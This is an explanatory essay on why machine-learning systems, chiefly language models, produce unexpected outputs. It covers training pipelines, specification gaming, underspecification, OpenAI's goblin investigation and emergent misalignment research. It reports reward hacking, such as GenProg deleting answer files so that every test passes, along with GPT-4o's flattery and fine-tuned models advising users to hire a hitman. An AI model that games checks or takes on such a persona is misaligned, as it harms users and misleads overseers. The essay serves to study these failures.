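# Unexpected outputs from machine-learning systems, and why they are hard to explain

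## What makes an output unexpected, and what would explain it?

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data. Programmers write the procedure and choose the data, but they do not write the rules that the finished system follows. Such systems recognise faces, sort job applications and, in the case of language models, write text. They also regularly produce outputs that their designers did not want or did not expect. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) collects such cases, including one in which a Chinese traffic camera reported a driver for holding a phone when he was only scratching his face. Other cases are stranger and less harmful, such as a chatbot that kept bringing up goblins.

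It is hard to explain why a system produced an unexpected output, partly because many steps lie between the data and the output, and partly because "unexpected" and "why" each have several meanings.

### From data to a reply

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its weights are the numbers inside the network that determine these probabilities. The pipeline is everything that turns data into an output, from the collection of text to the product on the user's screen.

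Apertus 1.5, a pair of models from Swiss public research institutions, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and training recipes as well as the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the training stages. Suppose a user asks the smaller model, which has 8 billion weights, what it is called.

The reply begins with the choice of training data. For the first two stages of training, the team took 47.5% of the text from one filtered collection of web pages, 20.1% from the best-rated tenth of another, and the rest from mathematics, code, translations and legal documents. The team chose the sources and their proportions, but with trillions of tokens, nobody chooses individual sentences. Even the proportions can go wrong unnoticed. The team threw away its first run of the 8-billion-parameter model, in which the launch scripts had left out the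 good English web text, the mathematics and the code. The files were spread across people's personal directories, and no single list of them existed. The peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) in that run was also twice as high as before. The restart corrected both faults, so comparing the two runs does not show how much damage each fault did.

Pre-training comes next. At each position in a text, the network gives some probability *p* to the token that actually follows. The loss at that position is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is near one and grows as *p* shrinks. An algorithm called the optimiser then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text. The Apertus team chose this objective, the optimiser and the order of the data. They also left a random subset of positions out of the loss to keep the model from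 memorising passages word for word. They left the optimiser to determine what each weight would come to represent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the strategies that this process produces as "inscrutable to us" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

A network fresh from pre-training continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training changes that. The boundary is blurry, since many developers now insert a phase of more specialised data in between, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as midtraining; the last main stage of Apertus pre-training already contains some data in the form of instructions and answers. Post-training proper had five stages for the 8-billion model:

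- Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, used a mixture with about 3.7 million text conversations.
- More fine-tuning followed on very long inputs, because the first round had damaged the model's ability to find things in them.
- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote answers and earned a reward when a program could confirm them, for instance when code passed all its tests.
- In preference training, the model wrote twelve replies to each prompt and a second language model scored them for helpfulness. Training then made the best reply more likely relative to the worst.
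- Finally, a judge model compared replies with a published charter of values and wrote feedback, and training moved the model towards the probabilities it would have given with that feedback in view.

The fine-tuning examples probably matter most for the question about the name. About 250,000 of them refer to the Apertus identity, mostly in the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation), but none is a dedicated question and answer about it. One borrowed dataset also included replies containing the name of a different model, EuroLLM. The team noticed and had other models rewrite them. If the team had missed these replies, Apertus might sometimes have given the wrong name, and users would have had little chance of guessing why.

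Throughout post-training, designers decide what to score, and optimisation finds some change in the weights that raises the score but can also affect other things. Typical replies from the larger, 70-billion-weight Apertus model grew from 253 to 495 tokens during the preference stage, although the judges' criteria were qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, not length.

After training, the weights stay fixed. Software puts the user's question into a chat template, which marks who is speaking. If the conversation has no system prompt, the template inserts a short one that gives the model's name. The name in the reply can therefore come from the weights as well as from the prompt.

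The network then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the next steps with an imaginary customer-service assistant that has only four possible next tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula turns the scores *z* into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

*T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. It changes the tokens' probabilities but not their scores. At a temperature of 1, the assistant's most likely next token, which looks up the customer's order, has a probability of about 64%, and the least likely, which denies the request, has a probability of about 2%. At 0.5, these probabilities are roughly 87% and 0.1%. At 2, they are about 45% and 8%, so a refusal that was rare at lower temperatures occurs about one time in thirteen.

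The software can pick the highest-scoring token every time, which removes chance but tends to produce repetitive text. More often it samples, drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picking the token whose share of that interval contains the number. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. The same weights, text, settings, numerical conditions and random seed always produce the same reply. A commercial service seldom holds all of these constant, because even the other requests in the same batch on a server can shift the scores slightly.

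*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each token has a 3% chance of being implausible, the probability of at least one implausible token in a 500-token reply is 1 − 0.97^500, or more than 99.9999%. Its further claim that one such token derails everything after it seems too strong, since Anthropic describes a case where a trick in the prompt led Claude to start a dangerous answer, but Claude turned to a refusal at the next sentence.

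### Unintended, unpredicted, unexplained

People call an output "unexpected" when it is unintended (nobody wanted it), unpredicted (nobody foresaw it), or unexplained (nobody can say what caused it). An output can be any one of these without being the others.

Chanda and Banerjee count any decision that goes against a system's design objectives as a failure. They report that a ten-year-old boy unlocked his mother's iPhone with his own face, which was plainly unintended. It was partly explained, because the phone unlocked for him when she had registered her face indoors at night but not when she had registered it in different light.

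In the reverse case, a machine does its job but its maker cannot explain how. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, imagine an engineer who uses artificial evolution to produce a litter-collecting robot, varying control programs at random and keeping those that clean best. The robot picks up 72% of the litter, and the customer is ready to buy it. But the engineer cannot fully explain how the sensor readings and motor commands produce the robot's odd trajectories. Ronald and Sipper use the term "unsurprising surprise" for success that the engineer expected but cannot explain.

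Invented facts in a chatbot's answers are unintended but to be expected, because next-token training always requires a guess. An output can also be unpredicted without being unwelcome. Anthropic's researchers set out to show that Claude writes rhyming verse word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Instead, they found internal activity corresponding to a rhyme such as "rabbit" before Claude had begun the line.

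Whether an output is unexpected also depends on who is predicting it. Receiving the name EuroLLM would have baffled a user of Apertus, but not someone who had read the dataset. Developers can be baffled too. Xu and colleagues ran a series of comparisons to find out why their model's performance on text slipped when training included images and audio, and the developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, report the same effect. The rhyme result comes closer to surprising the whole field, though Anthropic records only what its own researchers had expected.

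Ronald and Sipper propose a stricter standard that excludes surprise that comes from ignorance. Their observer knows the complete design in a language that describes the system's parts, and watches the system run in a different language that describes its behaviour. For a neural network, the first language is weights and connections and the second is inputs and outputs. Surprise counts only if the link between the two is still not obvious to this observer. They add that people are easy to surprise, so the better test is how long the surprise lasts once someone tries to reason it away.

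### Why a fully specified computation can still be unpredictable

A person can know every rule of a system and still not know what it will do. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is an example. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three are. These are the only rules, and they involve no chance.

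Some starting patterns in Conway's Game of Life are easy to predict. A two-by-two block, for example, never changes. It is harder to tell whether the R pentomino, a connected pattern of five living cells, will grow forever. It leaves debris and sends small patterns called gliders across the grid, then settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

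In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau based a definition on cases like this one. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if it follows entirely from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, including the starting state, but can be derived from them only by simulation, that is, by working through the steps. Bedau argues that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to work through the steps, though it would finish sooner.

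Bedau admits he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, and bases the claim on experience. For the Game of Life in general, however, it has been proved that no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down, because a universal computer can be built inside the game. Philosophers have also disputed what the definition captures. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection that it describes the limits of our knowledge and not a feature of the system, and according to *Setting the Demons Loose*, weakly emergent facts are unpredictable only in practice. Someone trying to predict what a machine will do doesn't need to settle that dispute, because they face the practical difficulty either way.

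Neural networks fit the pattern, except that the difficulty is the number of possible inputs. Ronald and Sipper say of networks that classify images or handwriting that an observer who knows all the weights still cannot predict the response to a new input without doing the exact computation. Running a network on a single input takes little compute, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of twenty tokens, by Hydari and Iqbal's count, and testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

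Testing can measure how often something happens. Bedau points out that although one generally cannot tell by inspection whether a random pattern in the Game of Life will soon produce a glider, one can run many random patterns and count how many do, which gives a reliable frequency. Testing can likewise measure how often a language model produces a certain kind of output, provided that the test inputs resemble those it will receive in use.

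### Four kinds of explanation

A simulation can give the right answer without helping anyone understand it. Bedau concedes that a derivation by simulation can be too detailed for anyone to survey. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses the same problem in neural networks: the full list of a network's operations is a valid causal explanation of its output, but it has little of the simplicity that a good explanation needs.

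A useful starting point is the view that explanations are answers to why-questions, which *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) takes from the philosophy of science. People who ask why a system produced a particular output tend to want to know one of four things: which part of the input mattered, what training data or reward produced the behaviour, what internal mechanism computed it, or under what conditions the output would have been different.

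Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the first three in parallel. Given an output f(x), one can assign a score to each feature of the input *x*, to each training example, or to each component of the network. The simplest methods all change one of these and measure how the output changes. One can score part of an image by covering it with a grey square, a training example by removing it and retraining the model, and a component by disturbing its activity while the network runs. Retraining a large model in this way takes far too much computation, so researchers have developed various approximations.

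All of these are what-if experiments, so the fourth question partly overlaps with the other three. But the conditions that change an output often lie elsewhere, such as in the temperature, the system prompt or the serving software. People also often ask about these conditions without caring which component or document was responsible. For example, the mother with the iPhone needs to know about the lighting.

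Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered Austin. They found features, meaning patterns of internal activity that correspond to some property, for Texas on the way to the answer. When they replaced these with the features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence on two of the four questions, the mechanism and one condition on which the output depended, although the method captures only a fraction of the computation. The experiment does not show which training documents gave the model its geography.

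In another case, Xu and colleagues found that their pre-trained model occasionally wrote out instructions for captioning images, or applied one stock caption format to images it did not suit. They traced this to a public dataset in which some captions still contained parts of the prompt used to generate them. The matching wording makes the source fairly certain, although retraining the model without those captions would test this directly. The dataset does not explain why only some images trigger the stray text.

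Correctly identifying when a problem occurs can also mislead people about why it occurs. When the Apertus team added the charter stage to the 70-billion-parameter model, the model got worse at mathematics. The problem went away without the stage, so they released the model without it. They discovered afterwards that the charter run and the run before it had used inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. With the settings fixed, training was stable and most abilities held steady, so the stage itself had not been the cause.

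Biologists have long used a similar division. Niko Tinbergen separated questions about an animal's behaviour into its immediate causes, its development, its function and its evolutionary history. Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions* explains to students that different answers to "Why does a bird sing?" can all be correct. Rahwan and colleagues applied the scheme to machines in 2019, in a framework that the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Machine Behavior* summarises. Within the study of mechanism, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) similarly argues that a network has several levels of description, that none is the uniquely real one, and that the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to do.

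Which explanations a researcher can find also depends on what they can access. Anyone with a chat window can vary a prompt and see how the reply changes, but tracing the mechanism behind a reply requires the model's weights, and tracing its origin requires the training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases and found that only two adequately reported the mix of languages in their pre-training data, and only three the mix of subjects. The 14 fully open releases all provided enough for others to reproduce the data, but none of the other 27, which published their weights, did. For those 27, an outsider can look for the mechanism behind a strange reply but has little hope of finding the text it came from.

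## Why does training produce behaviour nobody asked for?

Usually, many different sets of weights would score about equally well on the data and measures that designers choose. These sets mostly produce similar outputs on the kinds of example the designers thought to include, but their outputs can differ on everything else, and training returns just one of the sets.

Unwanted behaviour sometimes arises because it improves the score, which can happen when the score measures something slightly different from what the designers care about. It can also arise because it has no effect on the score. This second case is harder to notice, since the numbers that developers watch during training look the same with or without the behaviour.

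### High scores for the wrong thing

Specification gaming means earning a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted. Researchers ran into it long before chatbots. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures on computers. Most of these people, like Ronald and Sipper's imaginary engineer, kept the candidates that did best on a score called the fitness function.

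In 1994 Karl Sims wanted to evolve creatures, made of simulated blocks, that could travel over land. He scored each one by its average speed along the ground during ten simulated seconds, and hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motion. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. Some of them added a somersault to get further. Falling turns height into speed, and this speed raised the score just as walking speed would. Sims had to let each creature settle before the scoring began.

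Fixing a score can take more than one attempt. A later researcher, Krcah, bred creatures for jumping and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some became tall towers, which scored well while standing still. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some creatures then evolved into a long pole with a heavy head. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air and improved the score almost tenfold without any jumping.

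GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty software, found loopholes of the same kind. It scored each candidate program by the number of tests the program passed. For a broken sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order. In another experiment, the score compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave every candidate a perfect score.

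The testers had not thought to rule out a sorting program that returns nothing, because no human programmer would hand one in. Lehman and colleagues argue that fitness functions often leave out such implicit knowledge, and that a loophole is often easier to find than a real solution. They think exploiting these loopholes is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. This is the judgement of experienced practitioners rather than a measured frequency, since the organisers picked the best stories from 90 submissions. The reason for the creatures' high scores was obvious once someone watched them move.

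The reward signal in reinforcement learning serves the same purpose as the fitness function and has the same weakness. When the reward depends on people's approval, it can favour flattery, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

### Different models with the same score

Even a sensible score can leave important behaviour undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that score about equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast.

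In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. If S people out of N are still susceptible and I are infected, the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from early case counts. For example, a β of 0.3 with a D of ten days fits the early data as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of two days, because both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with ten-day infections, compared with less than 5% with two-day infections.

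D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart. Which pair the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D, which a programmer might set without much thought. The early data did not contain enough information to identify the correct pair. The equations were not at fault, because the researchers had generated the data from this same epidemic model.

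Their main image experiment used ResNet-50, a standard network for classifying pictures, and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the network 50 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples. They then ran all 50 models on the standard test and on several stress tests of behaviour that the standard test does not cover.

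| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Familiar objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The models' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the standard test. The correlation between the two scores was indistinguishable from zero, so a developer could not have used the standard test to pick a model that does well on pixelated pictures. Changing the seed had much less effect on scores for pictures of objects in varied settings, so underspecification does not make everything unstable. Even on the standard test, the models made the same number of mistakes but on different photographs,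 and any two of them disagreed about 16% of the time on average.

More data and a larger network improved average accuracy more than consistency between runs. The researchers took a larger network already trained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times. Average accuracy on pixelated pictures rose to 55.5%, but on pictures with altered contrast, the standard deviation in accuracy across the runs was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

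Researchers pre-trained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how alike two sentences are. The models did about equally well at the task but differed in how far they relied on stereotypes about who does which job. The correlation between a model's gender associations for various professions and the real share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe the general problem as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces.

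Some shortcuts come from the training data rather than the random seed. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Those marks did help in the training photographs, so training would favour any network that used them. If a behaviour returns every time developers retrain with a new seed, they should therefore look for its cause in the data or the reward. If it appears with only some seeds, chance is part of the explanation. Developers can seldom run this check on a large language model because repeating the full training costs too much.

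However, a blind search is more likely to find a solution that many different settings can produce. Lehman and colleagues describe two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer gently towards it, but many of the robots got there by spinning in curves. The researchers analysed the possible control settings and found that a very large range of them produced spinning, while the textbook solution needed a delicate balance.

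One popular idea is that neural networks learn the simplest feature that fits their training data, such as a tone or a format. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) treats this as one of several competing hypotheses about how trained traits spread.

### The goblin investigation

In late 2025 and early 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5 models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI's account of its search for the cause, describes a reward that favoured the wrong thing and how the habit then spread to situations where that reward did not apply.

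OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked how often it used certain verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked the team to include those words. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These are direct measurements, but the cause can't be inferred from them, and the increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

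Mentions of goblins rose much further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt describes a playful mentor who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy replies therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other replies.

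OpenAI reasoned that mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly if the models had merely picked up an internet fashion. That is plausible, but the clustering alone does not show that training was responsible. The prompt encourages whimsical answers, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than others do.

OpenAI then examined the reward signals. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

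This is better evidence than the traffic figures, because comparing outputs for the same task largely removes differences in subject matter. However, 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the preference appeared, not the size of the preference. The comparison also doesn't show whether the word itself raised the score, since replies that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word in otherwise identical replies and scoring them again, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

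The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it did not immediately explain why goblins appeared in other conversations. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions doubled with the prompt, for instance, they also roughly doubled without it, though from a different starting level.

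The company inferred from this that the habit had transferred. The same weights produce the replies in both conditions, so an adjustment that makes the model more likely to mention goblins under one prompt can easily do the same under another unless something in training counteracts this. (Transfer can have much worse results, as in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.) Transfer fits the parallel rise well, but something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. A run without the Nerdy reward would be the obvious control, but OpenAI does not describe one.

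The pattern is less tidy in comparisons between released models. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% for the Nerdy personality, 737% for Quirky, 265% for Friendly and 64% for the default, but fell for Efficient and Professional. These figures do not contradict the parallel rise, which OpenAI measured in samples taken during training, but they suggest that the habit did not transfer evenly, or that the personality prompts strongly affected how often it showed.

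OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for fine-tuning. If the reward has made a verbal tic more common, more of those examples contain it, and fine-tuning on them makes it more common still. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search shows that the data could have fed such a loop, but the loop's effect on the habit is inferred, and OpenAI does not estimate its size.

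The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 dropped. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had outside that personality. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

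As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction that forbade Codex to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (Willison, 2026). Even if later models stop mentioning goblins, that will not show whether the reward or the reused data did more harm, because OpenAI changed both. OpenAI's account also does not explain why outputs that mentioned goblins scored so highly for nerdy playfulness.

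Outsiders had much less evidence. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, written just before OpenAI published its explanation, describes trying to elicit mentions of goblins by asking five GPT models short questions, ten times each. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. The article treats the results as evidence against a side effect of training on human feedback and slightly favours a quirk of coding personas as the explanation, but a training reward was in fact involved.

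The questions were reasonable, but a habit that appears in metaphors may not appear in one-word answers. The blogger Scott Alexander came closer to explaining the habit without running any tests. He guessed that a few human raters had liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their preference, although OpenAI attributes the habit to a reward signal and does not mention raters.

### Accidental correlations in post-training data

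The goblin habit began with a reward, but ordinary fine-tuning examples can also teach things nobody intended. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from separate datasets, or chunks, each with its own purpose. One might teach a model to write code and another to refuse harmful requests.

Each training dataset has accidental features, such as a formal vocabulary or a particular layout. If formal prompts occur mostly in the coding dataset, a model can learn to respond to formal language with code. The training examples demonstrate the intended behaviour but rarely include cases where it shouldn't apply, which is a form of underspecification.

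Some of the resulting behaviour is bizarre. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It also said no all 20 times it was asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never said no in 20 attempts when "correct" was changed to "true". Researchers could not find a clear pattern in the wordings that caused the error.

They found many other failures with an automated search called SURF. It generates prompts, has a judge model score the replies for a chosen fault, and then concentrates on the kinds of prompt that produced the worst replies. To trace failures back to their origin, however, they needed a model with public training data. They chose Tülu 3, which the research institute Ai2 made by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, because Ai2 had released the post-training data. One of its faults was that it sometimes wrote code in answer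 to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Their tracing tool, TURF, works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the fine-tuning data and ten of every response, for example "uses formal vocabulary". TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning.
2. A judge model describes the faulty reply in ten phrases without being told what the fault is. A second judge, which does receive a definition of the fault, picks the phrases most responsible for it. For the unwanted code, one such phrase was that the response "provides extensive code examples".
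3. TURF retrieves the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that are most similar to this phrase, and looks up the prompts that went with them.
4. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among them. The suspected trigger is the feature of the faulty reply's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

The suspected trigger for the unwanted code was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" illustrates why, since it occurs about 2,000 times in the data and 85% of those are in a single coding dataset.

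Very small parts of the training data can also affect a model's behaviour. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote that Ai2 had made other companies' language models. TURF connected this with prompts about who created an AI model. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 fine-tuning examples (about 0.02%) were about Tülu 3's own identity. The model had apparently learned from them that Ai2 makes language models in general.

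A high count shows that two things occur together in the data, but it does not prove that one led the model to learn the other. The count is also not adjusted for how common a feature is in the data overall, so it favours common features. TURF can only find triggers that a language model would mention when describing a prompt. The experiments that changed prompts or training data are therefore stronger evidence.

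In one of these, the researchers changed only the prompts. One mathematics dataset in the Tülu 3 mixture used LaTeX, a typesetting notation for formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. About 65% of that dataset's responses used sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes makes up the library's output. When the researchers added LaTeX markup to other mathematics questions without changing their content, Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. This confirms that the notation triggers the behaviour, but not that training on this dataset caused it.

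Researchers changed the training data to test where a behaviour came from. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics questions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Models they trained without the phrase never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source.

Another test concerned a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of the prompts asked questions such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and their responses correctly denied that he did. Tülu 3 then also denied true inventions, including Benjamin Franklin's lightning rod. The researchers retrained models with fewer of these denials, or with extra examples that confirmed true inventions. Either change made false denials less common, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. Removing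 the wider pushback dataset also reduced false denials, so the 250 examples were not the only cause.

These habits persisted in larger models. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights share the same fine-tuning data, and all showed the correlations the researchers measured. The later stages of post-training, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some habits and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which. Tülu 3 also denied true inventions less often when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves denials. A habit that is clear in single-question tests may therefore be rarer in longer conversations.

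Murray and colleagues conclude that many surprising behaviours reflect patterns in the training data and are not mysterious emergent phenomena. The retraining experiments support this for the behaviours they tested. Patterns in the data cannot explain every surprise, however, because the 50 image classifiers learned from identical data and still behaved differently.

Even in the invention case, the data only partly explain the model's behaviour. The 250 examples fit the rule "deny false claims about inventions", but they fit the cruder rule "deny any claim about an invention phrased like this" equally well, so they don't explain why the model tended towards the cruder one. Examples of true claims about inventions help because they don't fit the cruder rule.

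## Why does training on one thing change behaviour elsewhere?

Tülu 3 learned too broad a rule about inventions, but its mistakes were still about inventions. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers on subjects its training examples never mention, as with the goblin habit, because all its answers come from the same weights.

Researchers have produced extreme versions of this effect. Models trained to write unsafe code began to recommend violence, and models trained on lists of numbers began to state a preference for cats. We now know a fair amount about what changes inside these models, but less about why training makes that change instead of a smaller one.

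### Emergent misalignment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the reply also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy. The requests do not mention security, and the replies are code with no comment or explanation.

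The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An ordinary copy of GPT-4o judged how harmful each answer was, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When a user complained of boredom, a fine-tuned model suggested searching the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make them woozy. When another user said she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman.

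Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Learning to write insecure code cannot be enough to make a model broadly misaligned. As a control, the researchers kept the same insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for instance to use in a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. This result counts against the explanation that insecure code is simply bad material to learn from, perhaps because it tends to appear near other unpleasant text on the internet.

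Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the replies. An assistant that slips a flaw into a beginner's program is harming the user, while one that supplies insecure code as an example for a class is helping. The control fits this idea but does not prove it, because the rewritten requests also give the model a simple rule to learn, which is to write insecure code when someone asks for it. A model that has learned this rule would probably change less elsewhere.

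Other comparisons rule out a simple loss of safety training. Models that researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. A Qwen model that had been pre-trained but not post-trained also became misaligned. That result is harder to interpret, because the model answered every question with code and the researchers had to frame their questions as part of a web programming task. If it writes a web page that pops up the message "join my cult", it is hard to say whether this is insecure code or misalignment.

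The effect was also stronger when the questions looked like the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers, even for models that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested only with ordinary chat questions could therefore miss the problem.

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that the effect did not depend on code by fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model more misaligned than the insecure code did. Correct answers in the same fields had no such effect.

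Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment when a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A score carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers inferred that broad misalignment is easy for training to produce, perhaps because the network already represents it internally.

To find this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large stock. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model read pre-training text, on the theory that the important concepts form at that stage. They then compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

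1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and measured the average activity of every feature.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activity to see whether misalignment appeared, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether misalignment fell. They limited the strength of these changes so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
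4. They read the documents in which the most effective features were most active.

Ten features stood out. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others concerned sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Raising the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, brought its misalignment score to 57%. Lowering the feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this one feature also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

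The proposed mechanism starts with pre-training, in which a network learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice then makes a malicious character more prominent, because this raises the probability of the training examples and so reduces the loss. The character's other outputs, such as opinions about humanity and ideas for making money quickly, also become more likely.

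This would explain why the classroom control is harmless, since a helpful teacher would also write the code the class needed. It also fits some of the reasoning models wrote before answering. After reinforcement learning on incorrect answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes wrote that it had a "bad boy persona".

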